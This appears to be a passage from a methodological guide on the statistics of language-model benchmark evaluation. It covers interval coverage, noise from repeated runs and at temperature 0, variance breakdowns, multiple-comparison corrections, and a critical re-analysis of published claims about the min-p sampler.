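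The choice of interval therefore matters mainly for small samples. With a score of 72.2% on 500 questions, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by 0.2 points at each end. On a 30-problem contest they differ by several points, and the normal interval can extend below 0% or above 100%. Large benchmarks can have the same problem when researchers report results by category. Bowyer and colleagues cite FrontierMath, which had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

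Student's t multiplier doesn't make intervals reliable for right-or-wrong answers on a handful of questions. When Bowyer and colleagues used it to compare two models, coverage improved, but the intervals were more than 100 points wide at the smallest sample sizes. If all the answers are correct, the SE is zero, so the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier.

### Grouped questions and pairs of models

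Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. The normal interval contained the true value too rarely, even with Miller's correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

This was a harsh test because the simulated correlation between two questions in the same group averaged about 0.6. Miller found that grouping raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, where each problem appears in ten languages, and by 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Those factors imply correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.1. Both benchmarks also have at least 250 groups, and the correction works better with many groups.

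For two models answering the same questions, every non-Bayesian interval for the difference contained the true value less often than its stated confidence level on small samples. But Bowyer and colleagues drew the two true accuracies independently, so the accuracies differed by 33 points on average. Two inference methods applied to one model are usually much closer. In further tests, the paired normal and paired Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the true accuracies were equal, but the Bayesian interval had better coverage when they were 3 or 8 points apart. The simulation therefore gives less reason to avoid the paired normal interval when testing a new sampler than when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

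Arawjo found in simulations that the paired Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, although Bowyer and colleagues say their methods do no worse on large samples. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it fits the data. The method probably deteriorates because fewer combinations fit as the amount of data grows, so the interval depends on only a handful of draws. More draws should fix this. The single-model Bayesian interval is unaffected because it has an exact formula.

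### Several answers per question

With repeated runs, analysts have to choose what to resample. Zhou and colleagues checked their intervals on 1,000 simulated data sets for each of three models, with 99 questions and five runs. Each type of interval has two coverage figures here, one for how often it contained the accuracy on new questions and one for how often it contained the accuracy on the fixed benchmark.

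| Procedure | Coverage, new questions | Coverage, fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Resample answers only | 11% to 46% | 86% to 91% |
| Normal interval from answer-sampling variance | 12% to 48% | 91% to 95% |
| Resample whole questions | 94% to 95% | 100% |
| Resample questions, then answers within them | 95% to 96% | 100% |
| Normal interval from question averages | 93% to 95% | 100% |

Resampling only the answers gives intervals that are far too narrow for new questions and somewhat too narrow for the fixed benchmark. With three runs instead of five, the intervals would cover the true value for the fixed benchmark only about 89% of the time, even with many questions.

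The table seems to favour resampling at both levels, which counts most of the answer noise twice. The job-search company Indeed reported the opposite conclusion on its engineering blog. It simulated 200 questions with five answers each and a true accuracy of 70%, and compared five bootstrap schemes over 2,000 trials.

| Scheme | Coverage | Average width in points |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question, resample questions | 96.0% | 12.7 |
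| Resample questions, draw one of five answers | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Resample whole questions with all five answers | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Resample questions, then answers within them | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Take the most common answer, resample questions | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The results differ because the simulated questions differ. Double counting makes the interval too wide by a factor of

√(1 + (R − 1)(1 − ICC) / (R × (1 + (R − 1) × ICC)))

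where R is the number of runs and ICC is the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues simulated ICCs from 0.59 to 0.96, where the excess width is at most about 5%. That happened to offset the slight narrowness of the percentile bootstrap on 99 questions. Indeed's simulated questions were almost equally difficult, with an ICC of about 0.025, and the formula gives an excess of 31%, which matches the table.

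A comparison of two inference methods can resemble Indeed's case more than Zhou and colleagues', because subtracting the scores cancels most of the variation in difficulty between questions. In the example of methods A and B, the ICC of the difference is 0.2, so with three runs the two-level interval would be 17% too wide and would cover the true difference about 98% of the time. It would rarely give a false positive, but it would miss real differences that a correct interval would detect.

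Resampling whole questions works at any ICC if there are enough questions, because it counts the answer noise only once. Drawing one answer per question fails because it gives the spread of a single run, while the score is an average of five runs. Taking the most common answer fails because it measures the accuracy of majority voting rather than the average accuracy of single answers. If every answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three answers is right 78% of the time.

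In Indeed's simulation, the normal interval calculated from the question averages covered the true value 94.7% of the time and had almost the same width as the bootstrap interval, so the bootstrap isn't essential here. Indeed still prefers it because it also handles measures that aren't simple averages, such as agreement beyond chance. The normal interval's good coverage doesn't contradict Bowyer and colleagues, since 70% accuracy on 200 questions gives plenty of both correct and incorrect answers.

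Resampling whole questions becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Anglin simulated texts written by different people, which have the same structure as answers to different questions. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling whole people gave intervals that contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for resampling people and then their texts. Both methods included an imaginary extra person with one success and one failure, to keep the interval from collapsing. An interval based on 20 people is about 10% too narrow without Student's multiplier. The second method offset this error because it counts the variation within each person twice, which made the interval about 10% wider. With only three texts each, the double counting is larger and the second method was too conservative.

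A more dependable remedy is to adjust the Wilson interval, which Anglin also tested. We first calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same standard error:

effective sample size = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / SE²

For method A, with 500 questions and three runs, the SE for new questions is 1.83 points. The effective sample size is about 600, only 100 more than a single run provides, even though there are 1,500 answers. Wilson's formula with a sample size of 600 gives an interval of 68.5% to 75.6%. With few questions, we also multiply the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t is Student's multiplier with degrees of freedom equal to the number of questions minus one. This reduces the effective size by 8% on a 30-problem contest. The Agresti–Coull interval is similar to Wilson's but adds two successes and two failures to the data. With 20 people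 and 30 texts each, the t adjustment raised its coverage from 93.0% to 94.7%.

Some benchmarks have more than two levels. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents that operate mobile apps, with several tasks per app, several configurations per task and several attempts per configuration. They resample within each app but keep the set of apps fixed, because the designers chose the apps deliberately. The choice of unit again depends on the claim, which here is about new tasks in these apps.

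D'Oro and colleagues also use Wilson intervals for individual configurations, and say that coverage is close to 95% with as few as three attempts, which is true for many success rates but not all. If the true rate is 90%, the Wilson interval covers it 97% of the time and the normal interval 24%. If the true rate is 95%, Wilson coverage drops to 86%. Three successes in three attempts give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%, so three runs leave the success rate on any one question very uncertain.

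When two methods answer the same questions, each resample must use the same questions for both. *Benchmaxxing Series* (cstorm125, 2026) simulated 2,000 benchmarks of 4,000 questions with eight runs per model. Resampling questions separately for each model detected a true 1-point gain in only 0.3% of the simulations. A paired t test on the per-question averages detected it in 99.5%, and gave false positives 4.8% of the time when the models were identical. Another procedure generated 30 artificial runs from the eight real ones and divided their SD by √30, as if they were independent. It gave false positives 40% of the time when the models were identical.

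## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation many times

Repeating one evaluation many times without changing anything shows how much real scores vary. Simulations may not show this variation accurately, because they are programmed to produce independent answers and real answers may not be independent.

Four recent studies repeated the same evaluation many times, each on different tasks. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks, using one type of GPU and one fixed software package. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They combined three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperatures, and ran each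 of the 12 settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten inference strategies, ranging from direct answers to tree searches, on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Most settings had 30 runs on each of six tasks, which had 50 to 109 questions each. For *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) submitted the same voting system 21 times to AIMO 3, a contest of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

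### How much the scores vary

Hochlehnert and colleagues state that the SD across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is too high for an SD. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so if the answers are independent, the true SD can't exceed 9.1 points. Even at that limit, 20 seeds would give an observed SD of 15 only about once in 10,000 tries. For MATH500 the limit is 2.2 points, so even the lower figure is too high.

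Elsewhere they describe the variation as up to 15% on AIME'24 and up to 13% on the 40-problem AMC'23, without calling it an SD. These figures may be the gaps between the best and worst seeds. Their main results table, which uses ten seeds for the small contests, is more believable. The same nine models have SDs of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME'24, averaging 5.7. The largest SD in that column is 8.9 points, just under the limit, for a model that averaged 48.3%.

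A range is a poor measure for comparing studies because it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores it averages 1.7 SDs with three runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues report ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs of a 500-task benchmark, but the SDs were only 0.7 to 1.8 points.

We can compare the SD across benchmarks of different sizes by dividing it by its limit, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N). The SDs in the last two rows of this table are calculated from question-level results in the LeetCode experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The others are SDs of run scores.

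| Model and benchmark | Questions | Runs | Mean (%) | SD (points) | Limit (points) | SD / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, AIME'24 | 30 | 10 | 28.7 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b with voting, AIMO 3 | 50 | 21 | 78.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 0.59 |
| Devstral-2 agent, temperature 0.2 | 500 | 10 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| DeepSWE-preview agent, temperature 1.0 | 500 | 10 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
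| Qwen3-32B agent, temperature 0 | 500 | 10 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LeetCode | 99 | 5 | 54.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-Turbo, LeetCode | 99 | 5 | 34.7 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.22 |

Most of the ratios are between 0.5 and 0.75, so when a paper reports only accuracy and the number of questions, multiplying the limit by 0.6 gives a reasonable first guess at the SD across runs. The guess is rough because the ratio depends on the model and the settings, and an SD from ten runs is itself uncertain. For example, the agent with a ratio of 0.97 could easily have a true ratio of 0.7.

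Answer sampling accounted for only 5% of the variance in Qwen-Turbo's evaluation, so a second run would have added almost no new information. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that stored responses caused this low share.

Voting doesn't remove run noise. Each run of the voting system sampled up to eight solutions per problem, stopped early if four agreed, and gave more weight to confident answers. The score still ranged from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an SD of 1.7 problems. Voting gives a stable result when one answer dominates, but when two answers are about equally popular, the winner can change from run to run.

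The limit can also reveal runs that differed in more than their random draws. The table by Hochlehnert and colleagues includes two MATH500 results, each from three seeds, with SDs well above the limit. One model scored 51.7 ± 5.5 and another 12.0 ± 6.5, while the limits on their SDs are 2.2 and 1.5 points. Chance would produce an SD as large as the first about once in 400 tries, so it might be due to chance, given how many results the table contains. An SD as large as the second would occur about once in 500 million tries, so either something must have shifted a whole run or the entry contains an error.

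The experiments also support the assumption that run scores are roughly normal. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a standard normality test on each of their 12 groups of ten scores, and 11 passed. But with only ten scores per group, the test can detect only large departures from a normal curve.

Potatmitis and colleagues measured how the 95% bootstrap interval narrows with more runs. For the strategies, the median width was about 5 points with three runs, 2.3 with ten and 1.7 with thirty. The thirty-run width implies a typical SD of about 2.4 points. With that SD, a t interval from three runs would usually be about 10 points wide. The bootstrap interval was half as wide because resampling only three scores understates the uncertainty. Readers who rely on these bootstrap widths would therefore underestimate how much they gain by going beyond three runs.

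### How noisy temperature 0 is

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents at temperature 0 varied as much from run to run as agents that sampled, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. The SDs were 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the temperatures that the models' developers recommend. (Bjarnason and colleagues write in their abstract that the SDs at temperature 0 exceeded 1.5, but three of the six did not.)

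The SD rose in four of the six cases when the temperature went to zero, and fell in none. None of the individual increases is significant, because with ten runs per setting one SD must be about twice the other, and the largest ratio was 1.7. Pooled over the six cases, the SD is 1.5 points at temperature 0 and 1.2 at the recommended temperatures, with a p-value of about 0.17. The data therefore give no evidence that greedy decoding makes these agents steadier, and only weak evidence that it makes them less steady.

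The tasks an agent solves can also change from one attempt to the next, even at temperature 0. With one scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt at that temperature, but it solved about 60% at least once in five attempts. A deterministic agent would have solved the same tasks each time.

This happens because runs diverge early, even at temperature 0. In the token records for the DeepSWE-preview agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of a typical attempt. In one pair of runs at temperature 0 on a bug in the web framework Django, the text was identical for 93 tokens. Then, in one run, the agent planned to search for a particular class and looked in a single file, while in the other it planned to check the source code and searched the whole directory. The first run inserted its patch in the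 wrong place and failed, and the second fixed the bug.

Potatmitis and colleagues found the same pattern with three inference strategies on three tasks. They compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and the middle half of the scores was about as widely spread at 0 as at 0.7, sometimes more so. Two of the nine combinations had no spread to compare, because one always scored 100% and the other always 0%.

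They conclude that random token choice is not the dominant cause of variation, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. Once two attempts have diverged, it hardly matters whether a random draw or a rounding difference separated them, and either cause alone may be enough to produce the full spread. If so, removing one cause would leave the spread unchanged even if it had caused most of the divergence at temperature 0.7. Some search strategies also make their own random choices, which the model's temperature doesn't control.

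On mathematics tasks, by contrast, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave more reproducible scores but lower accuracy. Their setup may explain the difference. They ran each model on a single GPU with identical software, so the batches that cause rounding differences probably varied less than on a commercial service, and their models wrote one answer without calling any tools. The amount of noise at temperature 0 therefore depends on the server and the task. A paper that reports a single run because it uses greedy decoding should show at least one repeat.

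### How often a few runs rank two methods correctly

Over ten runs at each temperature, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with an SD of 1.0 point between runs at both. The 95% interval for the difference on these tasks is 10.1 to 11.9 points. One run at each temperature would have been enough to rank them correctly, since the worst run at temperature 1.0 scored 28.8% and the best at temperature 0 scored 21.4%. The gap is also too large for the choice of tasks to explain. Even with one run each and no pairing by task, it would be four times the standard error that allows for sampling new tasks.

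For Devstral-2, the same experiment gave 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0, with SDs of 1.1 and 1.6. The 95% interval for the gain from greedy decoding is −1.0 to 1.6 points. Ten runs per setting are too few to show which temperature is better, or even to rule out a difference of one point. Bjarnason and colleagues describe the 0.3-point difference as well within the noise.

Many claimed improvements fall between these two cases. At the median SD of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent differ by at least 2 points about one time in three, and by at least 3 points about one time in six.

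*ReasonBENCH* shows directly how often luck reverses a ranking. The leading strategy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, was Fleet of Agents, which develops many partial solutions at once and keeps the promising ones. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and looking things up, came second. Fleet of Agents scored higher than ReAct in 77% of head-to-head runs.

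If run scores are normal with equal SDs, a 77% win rate means that the strategies' true mean scores differ by about one SD. With a gap that size, averaging three runs of each strategy would put them in the right order 90% of the time, but a t test on those six scores would find a significant difference only about one time in six. The 77% is itself an estimate. If it stands for 23 wins in 30 pairs of runs, its 95% interval is 59% to 88%.

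Across all six tasks, Fleet of Agents averaged 0.455 and the second-best strategy, a tree search, averaged 0.415. The intervals in the table by Potamitis and colleagues (0.45 to 0.46 and 0.40 to 0.42) are clearly separate, although they write that the two results overlap. Thirty runs were enough to establish the order on these questions.

Their ranking of strategies by stability is harder to trust. It lists self-consistency as the noisiest strategy within tasks, which would be surprising for a method based on voting. The index is supposed to be a strategy's variance after scores are scaled so that the pooled scores of all strategies have a variance of 1 on each task. The average over strategies then can't be much above 1, but the published values average 3.2. Until someone explains this discrepancy, we can't conclude from the index that voting is unstable.

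In Nitarach's experiment, a prompt telling the model to write code first scored 41 out of 50 on its initial run, against a baseline average of 39.3. Two repeats scored 38 and 34, which lowered the prompt's average to 37.7, below the baseline. With only the initial run, the prompt would have looked like an improvement.

He tested most other changes with a single run each, and concluded that more varied prompts steadily reduce accuracy and that a temperature of 1.0 is best. These runs can't establish either conclusion. Given the baseline SD of 1.7, a single run must differ from the baseline average by about 3.6 problems to be significant, and none of the other modified systems did, at least among those using the same model. Three increasingly varied mixtures of prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, and a temperature of 0.8 scored 40. The 15 modified runs averaged 37.9, which suggests (p ≈ 0.03) that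 the changes tended to lower the score, but doesn't show which ones did.

By contrast, a smaller model in the same system scored 35, 28 and 30. Its average of 31 is more than eight problems below the baseline, and three runs are enough to detect a gap of that size.

Testing many settings also gives chance more opportunities to produce a large difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature and top-p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ten seeds per setting on the small contests. Average accuracy changed by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p. At an SD of 5.7 points, a ten-run average on AIME'24 has an SE of 1.8. If top-p made no difference, the best and worst of eleven such averages would still differ by nearly 6 points for a typical model, and by 7 to 8 for the most variable of nine models. Most of the top-p effect could therefore be noise, but the temperature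 effect is about twice as large as chance would produce.

They also tested whether the evaluation software affects scores, using three seeds. On AIME'24, the model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another. They describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but this one is 4.5. It is still not clear evidence of an effect, because this model's SD of 3.2 points gives a p-value of about 0.08. A second model scored 26.6% with both programs, but this is equally weak evidence that the software makes no difference.

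### Why a "repeat effect" of 1.2% hides a quarter of the variance

Potatmitis and colleagues also split the variance in individual question scores by source. Tasks, strategies, questions and their interactions accounted for most of it, while repeats accounted for only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. Of the explained variance, they write, "What drives it is not rerun noise". A reader could easily conclude from this that repeated runs hardly differ and that answer sampling is negligible.

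The repeat effect measures only how far a whole run scores above or below the other runs of the same strategy on the same task. When answers vary independently, lucky and unlucky answers mostly cancel out, so the run's average barely moves. The variation on individual questions goes into the residual, the part that no listed source explains, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models.

Method A from the earlier example had 72.2% accuracy on 500 questions. The total variance of a single answer's score is 0.201, and answer sampling contributes 0.05 of it, or 25%. A run averages 500 answers, so the variance of its score is 0.05/500, or 0.0001, which is 0.05% of the total. A breakdown of this kind would show a negligible repeat effect and a residual of about a quarter. But a variance of 0.0001 corresponds to an SD of 1.0 point across runs, which is what makes it hard to tell methods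 A and B apart.

The residual in *ReasonBENCH* should consist mostly of such noise, since the breakdown already accounts for each strategy's average performance on each question, leaving only the differences between attempts. Some of these differences may come from the grader, because another language model judges the answers for one of the tasks.

Even independent answers produce a small repeat effect, so only a larger one suggests that answers within a run are related. If the shares are ordinary sums of squares, independent answers should give a repeat effect of about 1/(N − 1) of the remaining noise for a task with N questions. With 50 to 109 questions per task, that is roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of the total variance. The 0.6% for models is at the top of that range. The 1.2% for strategies is two to four times as large as expected, which suggests that something sometimes raised or lowered the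 scores of whole runs. An interruption at the model's provider could do this, but the published breakdown isn't enough to identify the cause.

One experiment in the study reduced the spread between runs. In a tree search, the model judges which partial solutions look promising. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the researchers replaced those judgments with correct ones from a program. All three search strategies tested then scored higher and varied less. Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers also raised accuracy, but left the width of the intervals almost unchanged. For search methods, at least, part of the variation between runs comes from unreliable judgments made during the search.

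### Whether more runs make a comparison more precise

Zhou and colleagues conclude that repeating an evaluation adds little precision, while Wang concludes that averaging repeated answers can greatly increase the power to detect differences. Both divide the variance into a part from sampling answers and a part from sampling questions, and each is right about what they measured.

Zhou and colleagues studied the standard error of a single model's score as an estimate of its performance on new questions. Unlimited runs would remove only the part of that error that comes from sampling answers. This would shrink the standard error by 14% for the median model, and by 2% to 23% across models. Wang studied the difference between two models on the same questions. He had about 1,000 answers per question for MATH500, where the question-sampling standard error of a difference was typically less than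 half the answer-sampling standard error. In those cases, averaging over enough answers would cut the total standard error by at least 55%.

The gap between these figures arises largely because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the question-sampling variance. The answer-sampling noise from both models adds up instead, because their random errors are unrelated.

Wang fits his data with a simple statistical model, which assumes that two LLMs of equal accuracy have the same chance of success on each question and that these chances follow a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. With his parameters, half the variance of one LLM's score from a single run comes from the questions and half from the answers, so even unlimited runs would reduce its SE by only 29%. The questions add no variance to the difference between the two LLMs' scores, so more runs can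 bring the SE of the difference as close to zero as desired. Real LLMs don't match this closely, and Wang finds that the questions still add some variance to the difference on most benchmarks.

The LeetCode results show both patterns. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 48.7% of the 99 problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 41.6%. The bootstrap gave DeepSeek a 97.9% chance of being ahead, which implies an SE of about 3.5 points for the difference. Removing the answer noise from that figure leaves a question-sampling variance of roughly 0.084, compared with 0.098 for answer sampling, so the answers add slightly more noise to the difference than the questions do. Compared with a single run of each model, unlimited runs would reduce the SE of DeepSeek's score by 15% and the SE of its lead over Claude by about 32%.

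Temperature accounts for more of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 where they could, while Wang found that answer noise usually dominates at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. Question noise can be the larger part at low temperatures, as in his CRUXEval results at 0.2, and repeating the evaluation then removes less of the total noise.

Repetition also helps more when a benchmark has many questions of middling difficulty, which a model may pass on one attempt and fail on another. In the LeetCode experiment, the models on average passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, so only about 20% had mixed results. The coding agents were less consistent. Over five attempts, DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on 37% of tasks with one scaffold, and Devstral-2 on 27% with the other.

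Repeated runs should be especially useful for comparing two inference methods that use the same model, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Compared with a single run, endless runs would reduce the SE for new questions by 13% for method A's score alone. They would reduce it by 55% for A's lead over method B, where the question-sampling variance is 0.02 and the answer-sampling variance is 0.08. A laboratory therefore has good reason to pay for many runs when comparing two samplers, but little reason when reporting one accuracy figure.

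The number of significant differences also depends on whether the comparison is meant to cover new questions or only the ones used. Zhou and colleagues ran each model five times on 99 problems. For new questions, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were not significantly different, and the 95% interval for a model's rank covered two to four positions for every model but one. For the 99 problems alone, nine of the 15 pairs differ significantly if we calculate the SEs from the published answer-sampling variances. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite led Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points, which is 3.5 standard errors on these problems but not a significant lead on new problems of this kind. More runs would separate more pairs on the fixed benchmark, but the comparison on new questions also needs more problems.

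The pattern Wang describes has exceptions. Some models served through vLLM gave more repeatable answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings, so question noise made up a larger share of their total noise. On multiple-choice tests where a model scores close to random guessing, two models' successes are nearly unrelated, so less of the noise cancels when they are compared.

He also warns that a precisely measured difference may not be useful. Suppose two models answer every true-or-false question correctly with probabilities of 60% and 61%. Enough runs would make even this small difference statistically significant, but a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100%. Averaging over runs estimates the accuracy of single answers, and an advantage in that accuracy can disappear when the models are used with voting.

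## Re-analyses of published claims

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reported that a new sampler, min-p, produces better and more varied text than top-p and other standard samplers. The paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the original paper's data, ran new experiments totalling about 6,000 GPU-hours, and concluded that min-p improves neither quality nor diversity.

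### How min-p chooses tokens

Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability:

threshold = p_base × probability of the most likely token

The sampler discards every token below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and draws one token. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a p_base of 0.05 to 0.1.

In one example from the min-p paper, a model completes a definition of a rainbow. At temperature 1 it gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4%, with 8.1% for "sunlight" and 3.4% for "water". With p_base at 0.1, the min-p threshold is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, which leaves "light" at 38.2% and includes many wrong words. When no next word is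 very likely, min-p keeps more options. In the middle of a fantasy story, for example, the most likely next word has a probability of 11.9%, so the threshold drops to 1.19% and many words remain available.

Min-p should therefore help most at high temperatures. The results of Nguyen and colleagues for the model Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, fit that expectation (accuracy in %):

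| Temperature | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 39.4 | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 39.4 | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 |

At a temperature of 1.5, min-p is so far ahead that no significance test is needed. But accuracy is highest at low temperatures, where the best top-p setting scored 40.0% and the best min-p setting 40.3%, a gap of four problems. Which sampler is better depends on whether we compare them at the same temperature or each at its own best temperature.

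### Twelve tests on the human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories written by Llama 3 70B. The study covered temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a "high diversity" setting (top-p 0.9, min-p 0.05) and a "low diversity" setting (top-p 0.1, min-p 0.2). Raters read three stories from each setting and scored the set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Of 70 raters, 54 passed the attention checks.

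The original paper stated that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", and supported this with a single paired t test. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested the high-diversity settings one by one. They compared min-p with top-p and with plain sampling, which discards no tokens, using one-sided t tests paired by rater. These are the 12 p-values:

| Rating | Min-p compared with | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
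|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Plain sampling | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Quality | Top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Diversity | Plain sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity | Top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below 0.05. But multiple comparisons make at least one false positive more likely. If min-p had no advantage anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

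The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, here 12, which gives a threshold of 0.0042. Only the advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 passes. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5% even when the tests are related, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the 12 tests' individual chances of a false positive.

The Holm correction gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and sometimes finds more significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the second smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the second smallest is 0.006 and its threshold is 0.0045, so Holm also leaves one significant result.

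Both corrections identify particular settings where min-p is better. The claim that min-p is *consistently* better requires an advantage in all 12 comparisons, so the intersection-union test supports it only if all 12 p-values are below 0.05. The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because if one of the advantages isn't real, all 12 p-values can fall below 0.05 only if that comparison gives a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance. The largest p-value is 0.378, so the ratings don't show that min-p is consistently better.

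These results don't refute the claim either, because the intersection-union test requires all 12 comparisons to be significant. If min-p were truly better in all 12, and each test were independent with 80% power, that would happen only 7% of the time.

### Why pooling the settings misled

The single t test in the original paper pooled every setting and both ratings, so it tested only whether min-p scored higher than top-p on average. A sampler can score higher on average because it has a large lead in a few settings, even if it has almost no lead in the rest.

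In the published average ratings, min-p led top-p by 3.2 points in the low-diversity settings and by 0.4 points in the high-diversity ones, so about 90% of the pooled lead came from the low-diversity half. Those settings used top-p at 0.1, which usually keeps only the most likely token. The three stories in a set were therefore nearly identical, and raters gave them diversity scores of about 2 out of 10. The pooled result mostly reflects the repetitive stories that top-p produces at a poor setting. Nguyen and colleagues had described the low-diversity settings as "quite experimental", and they replaced the 0.1 with 0.9 in a later study.

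The original paper also left out the ratings for plain sampling, which were a third of those collected. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the results table after Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out the omission. In the low-diversity settings, plain sampling outscored min-p on both quality and diversity at temperatures 1 and 2. At temperature 1, for example, plain sampling scored 7.08 for diversity and min-p scored 5.83.

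Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the case against min-p when they call it "largely indistinguishable" from the other samplers. One difference survived the Bonferroni correction, and min-p had the highest average for both quality and diversity at all three temperatures in the high-diversity half. If the three samplers were equivalent, min-p would come first for quality at all three temperatures only one time in 27. This is only a hint, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. Raters also always saw min-p as "Model C", so the label or order may have influenced them.

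Their choice of the high-diversity half also affects the count of one in 12. They gave reasons for the choice, including the poor top-p setting, but they made it after the results were public. In the other half, min-p leads top-p by 3 to 15 standard errors in six comparisons.

The study's design limits both analyses. All 54 raters read the same three stories from each setting, so the error bars reflect disagreement between raters but not how much the stories would vary from run to run. Adding raters would measure the quality of those three stories more precisely but would reveal little about the stories from another run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity score for each set is only a point estimate. A better design would generate many sets of stories and show each to only a few raters.

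### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Researchers usually try several settings of a new method and report the best one. Its score is biased upward because the highest-scoring setting is likely to have benefited from chance.

Suppose every setting of two samplers has a true accuracy of 60%, and each score is a three-run average with a standard error of 1 point. With normally distributed errors, the best score is on average too high by this much:

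| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of the best score, in points | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

If researchers compare the best of ten settings of their own sampler with a single setting of the baseline, their sampler will appear 1.5 points better even though the two are equally accurate. This bias is proportional to the standard error. On a 30-problem contest with an SD of 5.7 points across runs, a three-run average has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the bias would be about 5 points.

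Nguyen and colleagues report gains over greedy decoding, much of which may come from this bias. The largest gain is on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions, where Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 27.2% to 32.4%. They tested five sampler settings at each of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. The 20 scores average 28.3% with an SD of 1.9 points, and chance could produce an SD of up to 2.1 points between runs at this accuracy. If all the settings were equally good and the 1.9-point SD came entirely from chance, the best of the 20 scores would be 31.9% on average.

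A fresh run of the winning setting removes the bias, and one of the paper's experiments includes one. In a creative writing test called AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compared about 700 responses from each setting with responses from plain sampling at temperature 1. Min-p at temperature 1.5 won 56.5% of the comparisons, the highest of nearly 40 results and the one in the paper's main table. The same setting with another seed won 52.9%, and the 95% interval for that result includes 50%, which would mean no advantage.

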